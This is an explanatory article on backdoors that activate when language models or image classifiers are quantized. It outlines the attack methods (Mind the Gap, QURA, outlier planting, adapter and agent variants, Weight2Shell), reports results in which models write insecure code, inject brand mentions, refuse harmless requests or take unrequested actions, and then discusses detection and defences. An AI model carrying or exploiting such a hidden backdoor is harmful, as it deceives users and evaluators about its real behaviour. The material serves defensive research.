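At 4 bits with steps of 1/7, every weight between 0.214 and 0.357 rounds to 0.286, so models with different full-precision weights can become identical after rounding. In the two-weight classifier, the first weight can be anywhere in that range and the second anywhere between −0.643 and −0.5 without moving the 4-bit boundary from b = 0.5a. The full-precision boundary can lie anywhere from b = 0.333a to b = 0.714a. Someone who tests the weights 0.22 and −0.64 at full precision will find that the input a = 1, b = 0.45 belongs to class B, but the device will put it in class A.

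An attacker can exploit the rounding of all of a language model's billions of weights. They first train the model to misbehave and work out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. They then train the model to behave well again while keeping each weight within its range. The published model passes its tests at full precision but misbehaves again once quantized. Text removed by unlearning also returned at 4 bits for a similar reason, though nobody had planned it.

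Most backdoors activate when the input contains a particular word or pattern. In the language-model versions of this attack, the rounding activates the backdoor, so the quantized model misbehaves on ordinary requests.

### From image classifiers to GGUF

The first attacks of this kind, from 2021, targeted image classifiers. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) names two early examples: Qu-ANTI-zation, which used rounding errors to cause misclassifications the attacker chose, and PQBackdoor, which worked more reliably across quantization methods. In 2024, Kazuki Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich extended the idea to language models, but their attack worked only for simple formats, where an attacker can calculate the exact range of each weight.

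Both llama.cpp and ollama, a similar program, use a file format called GGUF. Its most popular quantization methods, the k-quants, divide the weights into small blocks and search for the scale and offset that give each block the smallest error. Changing one weight can change the scale for the whole block, and so how the other weights are rounded. This prevents an attacker from calculating exact ranges within which the weights can change without altering the quantized model, so it looked like a possible defence.

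*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that the attack works even with approximate ranges for the weights. The method lets most weights move only between their current value and their rounded value, and holds a few important ones fixed. In the example with steps of 1/7, a weight of 0.30 could move only between 0.30 and 0.286. Some weights still round to a different value, but most do not, and the quantized model keeps the bad behaviour.

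The researchers attacked three language models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and two smaller Qwen2.5 models, in nine GGUF data types with about 2 to 6 bits per weight. They trained separate models to write insecure code, to mention McDonald's, or to refuse harmless requests. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the Llama models did so when the attacker had prepared each one for all nine types at once. The digit after the Q in a type's name is the approximate number of bits per weight.

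| Version | Insecure code | Mentions McDonald's | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, full precision | 28.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Tampered, full precision | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Tampered, Q2_K | 76.9 | 25.1 | 26.6 |
| Tampered, Q3_K_S | 88.7 | 23.9 | 21.1 |
| Tampered, Q3_K_L | 75.0 | 62.1 | 31.7 |
| Tampered, Q4_K_M | 63.9 | 77.1 | 23.4 |
| Tampered, Q5_K_S | 63.3 | 85.9 | 22.6 |
| Tampered, Q6_K | 69.2 | 55.9 | 23.5 |

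The largest increases from the full-precision to the quantized model were 88.7 points for insecure code, 85.0 for injected content and 30.1 for needless refusals. Other data types gave smaller increases. The figure for code is high partly because the tampered model produced unusually little insecure code at full precision. Compared with the untouched model, the increase was 60 points. The low rate at full precision still helps the attacker, because a model that seems to write safer code than other models will attract users.

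An ordinary quality check would not reveal the attack. On MMLU, the model trained to write insecure code scored 65.6 per cent at full precision and 64.8 per cent in Q4_K_M. When the same method was applied to four chat models with 1 to 3 billion weights, they complied with at most 15 per cent of harmful requests at full precision but with 75 to 94 per cent in Q4_K_M. Converting untampered models to Q4_K_M hardly changed how often they refused.

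A user can download a backdoored model from someone who quantized it without knowing about the attack. Egashira and colleagues describe how volunteers often convert popular models to GGUF and upload the results for others.

### When the attacker does not know the format

An attacker who publishes a model has to guess how others will quantize it. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, measured what happens when the guess is wrong. They tampered with two translation models, NLLB and M2M100, so that after quantization the models would swap allies and enemies when translating military messages from English to Ukrainian. At 16 bits, neither model swapped any of these terms. At 8 bits, NLLB swapped 56 per cent and M2M100 83 per cent, so using 8 bits, which mostly avoids accidental losses of safety, does not stop a deliberate attack.

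In another experiment, the researchers prepared the attack for 8 bits and then quantized the models in other ways. NLLB swapped 84 per cent of the terms at 8 bits, 46 per cent in a 4-bit format called NF4, and 5 per cent in two other 4-bit formats. M2M100's rate fell from 86 per cent at 8 bits to about 5 per cent in NF4. Changing the format can therefore disable a backdoor, but it is not a reliable defence. All these figures come from single runs with artificial messages. NLLB's two results at 8 bits were 56 and 84 per cent, so the figures may vary a good deal.

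Later attacks are stronger or depend less on the quantization format. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) improves the training that separates good behaviour from bad. In tests reported in *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026), this attack made a quantized Gemma 2 model mention McDonald's in 99 per cent of replies, compared with 38 per cent for the 2024 attack. Another approach plants a few very large weights in the model, like the weight of 10 in an earlier example. These stretch the scale until many of the other weights round to zero. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) mentions an attack of this kind that covers GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF.

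The same paper introduces an attack in which the attacker does not change the main model and publishes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that people add to a model to specialize it. The adapter becomes malicious when the user quantizes the main model. *AGENTQ* (2026) extends quantization backdoors to agents, which are language models that use other software on the user's behalf, so the hidden behaviour can include actions as well as text.

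### A compromised rounding step

An attacker who controls the quantization software can also put a backdoor in a model that was harmless before quantization. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2025) demonstrates this with an attack called QURA. Developers often use open-source tools or outside services for quantization, and QURA assumes that someone has added malicious code to the part that does the rounding.

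Quantization software often rounds each weight to the nearest value it can store, but it can also round the other way. At 4 bits, for example, it can store a weight of 0.30 as 2 or 3, which stand for 0.286 and 0.429. Legitimate methods such as AdaRound use this choice to preserve accuracy. The QURA attack uses it to make the model respond to a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a photo. It picks the rounding directions that strengthen this response with little loss of accuracy, and uses the remaining weights to compensate for that loss. The attacker needs only the small set of sample inputs that users normally supply for quantization, not the training data or any control over training.

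The table shows the CIFAR-10 results in per cent. ViT is a small transformer for images. Success is the share of images with the trigger that the model assigns to the class the attacker chose.

| Network | Bits | Accuracy, normal rounding | Accuracy, QURA | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 87.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 35.1 |
| VGG-16 | 4 | 90.3 | 89.7 | 99.9 |
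| VGG-16 | 8 | 91.1 | 90.5 | 61.3 |
| ViT | 4 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| ViT | 8 | 97.5 | 97.2 | 99.2 |

At 8 bits, each rounding choice changes a weight less. This partly protected ResNet-18 but hardly helped ViT. On a harder dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, QURA reached 95 per cent success against the 8-bit ResNet-18 but cut its accuracy from 53 to 20 per cent, a drop that a developer would notice.

None of the papers on DIVA or on quantization backdoors reports a case outside an experiment. Chen and colleagues cite other incidents in support of their scenario, including an attack through fake Python infrastructure that affected more than 170,000 users. They also cite an intern at ByteDance who allegedly planted malicious code in the company's AI training system in 2024. These incidents make a tampered quantization tool plausible, but neither involved one. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring,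 because users could easily mistake the effects of a quantization backdoor for ordinary loss of quality.

### Looking for backdoors in quantized models

Backdoor detectors can miss a backdoor in a quantized model even when they find it in the original. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) trained two ResNet-18 classifiers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for traffic signs, with a backdoor triggered by a white square in the corner of an image. The backdoor already worked at full precision. They ran five detectors on each network, for ten tests at each precision. The detectors found the backdoor in two of the ten tests at 32 bits, none at 8 bits and one at 4 bits. At 8 bits, the backdoor still worked on more than 99 per cent of images.

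All three detections came from Neural Cleanse. For each class, this detector searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model output that class, and it flags the model if one class needs an unusually small pattern. On the 32-bit CIFAR-10 network, the attacker's class needed a pattern of size 216, against a median of 282. On the 8-bit network, the search returned 27.9 for every class.

Identical results for all ten classes suggest that Neural Cleanse's search failed, probably because it relies on gradients and the 8-bit software did not provide useful ones. The other results fit this explanation. The 8-bit networks had the same accuracy as the 32-bit ones to one decimal place, so rounding had barely changed them. The study used PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which normally leaves convolutional layers at full precision, and ResNet-18 consists almost entirely of such layers. The 4-bit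 tests rounded the weights but kept floating-point arithmetic, which preserves gradients, and Neural Cleanse still worked on the traffic-sign network. It failed on the CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy had fallen from 91 to 53 per cent.

The experiment is therefore better evidence about running detectors on integer software than about backdoors becoming harder to find. Pandey and Ye recommend scanning the full-precision model before quantizing it. That works for ordinary backdoors but misses those that rounding creates or activates. A developer could check for these by also scanning a copy that uses the rounded weights with floating-point arithmetic.

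Even a detector that works against some attacks can miss others. Neural Cleanse flagged seven of the nine image classifiers that Chen and colleagues attacked with QURA, but none after they adapted the trigger to evade it. Detectors that search for a trigger in the input are also of little use against language models that misbehave on every kind of request once quantized.

### Testing the version that ships

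The most direct defence is to test the quantized model as thoroughly as the original. Dardini and colleagues note that this would have exposed the bad behaviour in all their experiments. Such testing requires no new technology and also catches accidental damage from rounding.

The tests still have to cover the right behaviour, because a developer who measures only accuracy and refusals would not notice that a model recommends a particular brand. Giving the original and quantized models the same varied prompts and comparing their replies can reveal changes nobody thought to test for. Ordinary rounding also changes some replies, but an increase of 60 or 80 percentage points in one kind of reply would stand out. Rare misbehaviour is harder to find. If the model misbehaves on one prompt in a thousand, a test with a thousand random prompts will miss it about 37 per cent of the time.

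### Disturbing the attacker's rounding

A developer who has the full-precision model can also quantize it in a way the attacker did not plan for. The simplest method is to add a little random noise to the weights first, so that many of them round to different values. Egashira and colleagues found that this made their GGUF models write secure code again. The right amount of noise differed tenfold between models. A standard deviation of 0.001 suited one Qwen2.5 model, but Llama 3.1 needed only 0.0001 and became noticeably less capable at 0.001. A defender who does not know what the attack looks like cannot easily tell which amount is right.

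Newer defences are more selective. QuantGuard adjusts whether each weight rounds up or down. QVec, the method from *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, counteracts the overall shift that quantization causes in the weights. ReQOR, by Seo and colleagues, relies on the tampered model still behaving well at full precision. It runs harmless prompts through the quantized model, finds the directions in which each layer's output differs most from the full-precision layer's output, and adds a small correction along them. The defender does not have to know whether there is a backdoor or what it does.

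Noise and QuantGuard worked about as well as ReQOR in most tests against backdoors that keep each weight within its rounding range, though QuantGuard left one Gemma 2 model complying with 63 per cent of harmful requests. The defences differed much more against the attack that plants outliers. The table shows average percentages over eight combinations of model, behaviour and format in which that attack had worked.

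| Defence | Attack success | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 63.4 |
| Noise | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| QVec | 65.6 | 62.3 |
| QuantGuard | 69.4 | 63.3 |
| ReQOR, small correction | 6.9 | 63.6 |
| ReQOR, full correction | 0.3 | 64.0 |

Seo and colleagues suggest that QuantGuard fails because it only chooses between neighbouring values, while the outliers distort the spacing between them. In their tests on models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights, ReQOR's small correction increased the average model size from 2.81 to 2.90 GiB. The full correction increased it to 4.90 GiB, which loses a good part of the space quantization saved. They did not test attackers who know about ReQOR and try to hide the change from harmless prompts. ReQOR also needs the full-precision weights, so someone who downloads only a finished GGUF file cannot use it.

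### Trusted weights and signed files

Users can prevent most of these attacks by getting the weights directly from a developer they trust and quantizing them with a trusted tool. Both precautions are necessary, since QURA compromises a clean model while quantizing it. Any adapter must also come from a trusted source.

To check for a tampered quantization tool, Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the quantized weights with the originals. Rounding to the nearest value never moves a weight by more than half a step, unless the weight lies outside the range. At 4 bits with steps of 1/7, storing 0.30 as 0.429 moves it by 0.129, over the limit of 0.071. This test is less conclusive for methods such as AdaRound, which sometimes legitimately round the other way. In that case, a developer can repeat the quantization with a separately obtained copy of the tool, using the same settings and sample inputs,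 and investigate any differences between the resulting files.

A digital signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is safe. An attacker can sign their own model, and an honest developer can sign one with a hidden backdoor. Quantization also produces a new file, which the signature on the original does not cover. A signature is therefore most useful when it is added to the quantized file after testing.

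The same model file can behave differently on different machines. In *Weight2Shell* (2026), the security firm CertiK loaded weight files with matching digital fingerprints on a Mac and on an Nvidia A100 data-centre chip, and sent the same greeting to a coding agent using each. The agent using the Mac opened the calculator program, while the one using the A100 only replied politely. CertiK had trained the model to exploit a difference in how the two systems handle extremely small numbers, some of which become zero on the Mac. The hardware, rather than quantization, triggered this behaviour, but as with quantization attacks, testing a model on a server does not establish how it will behave on the phone or laptop where it will run.
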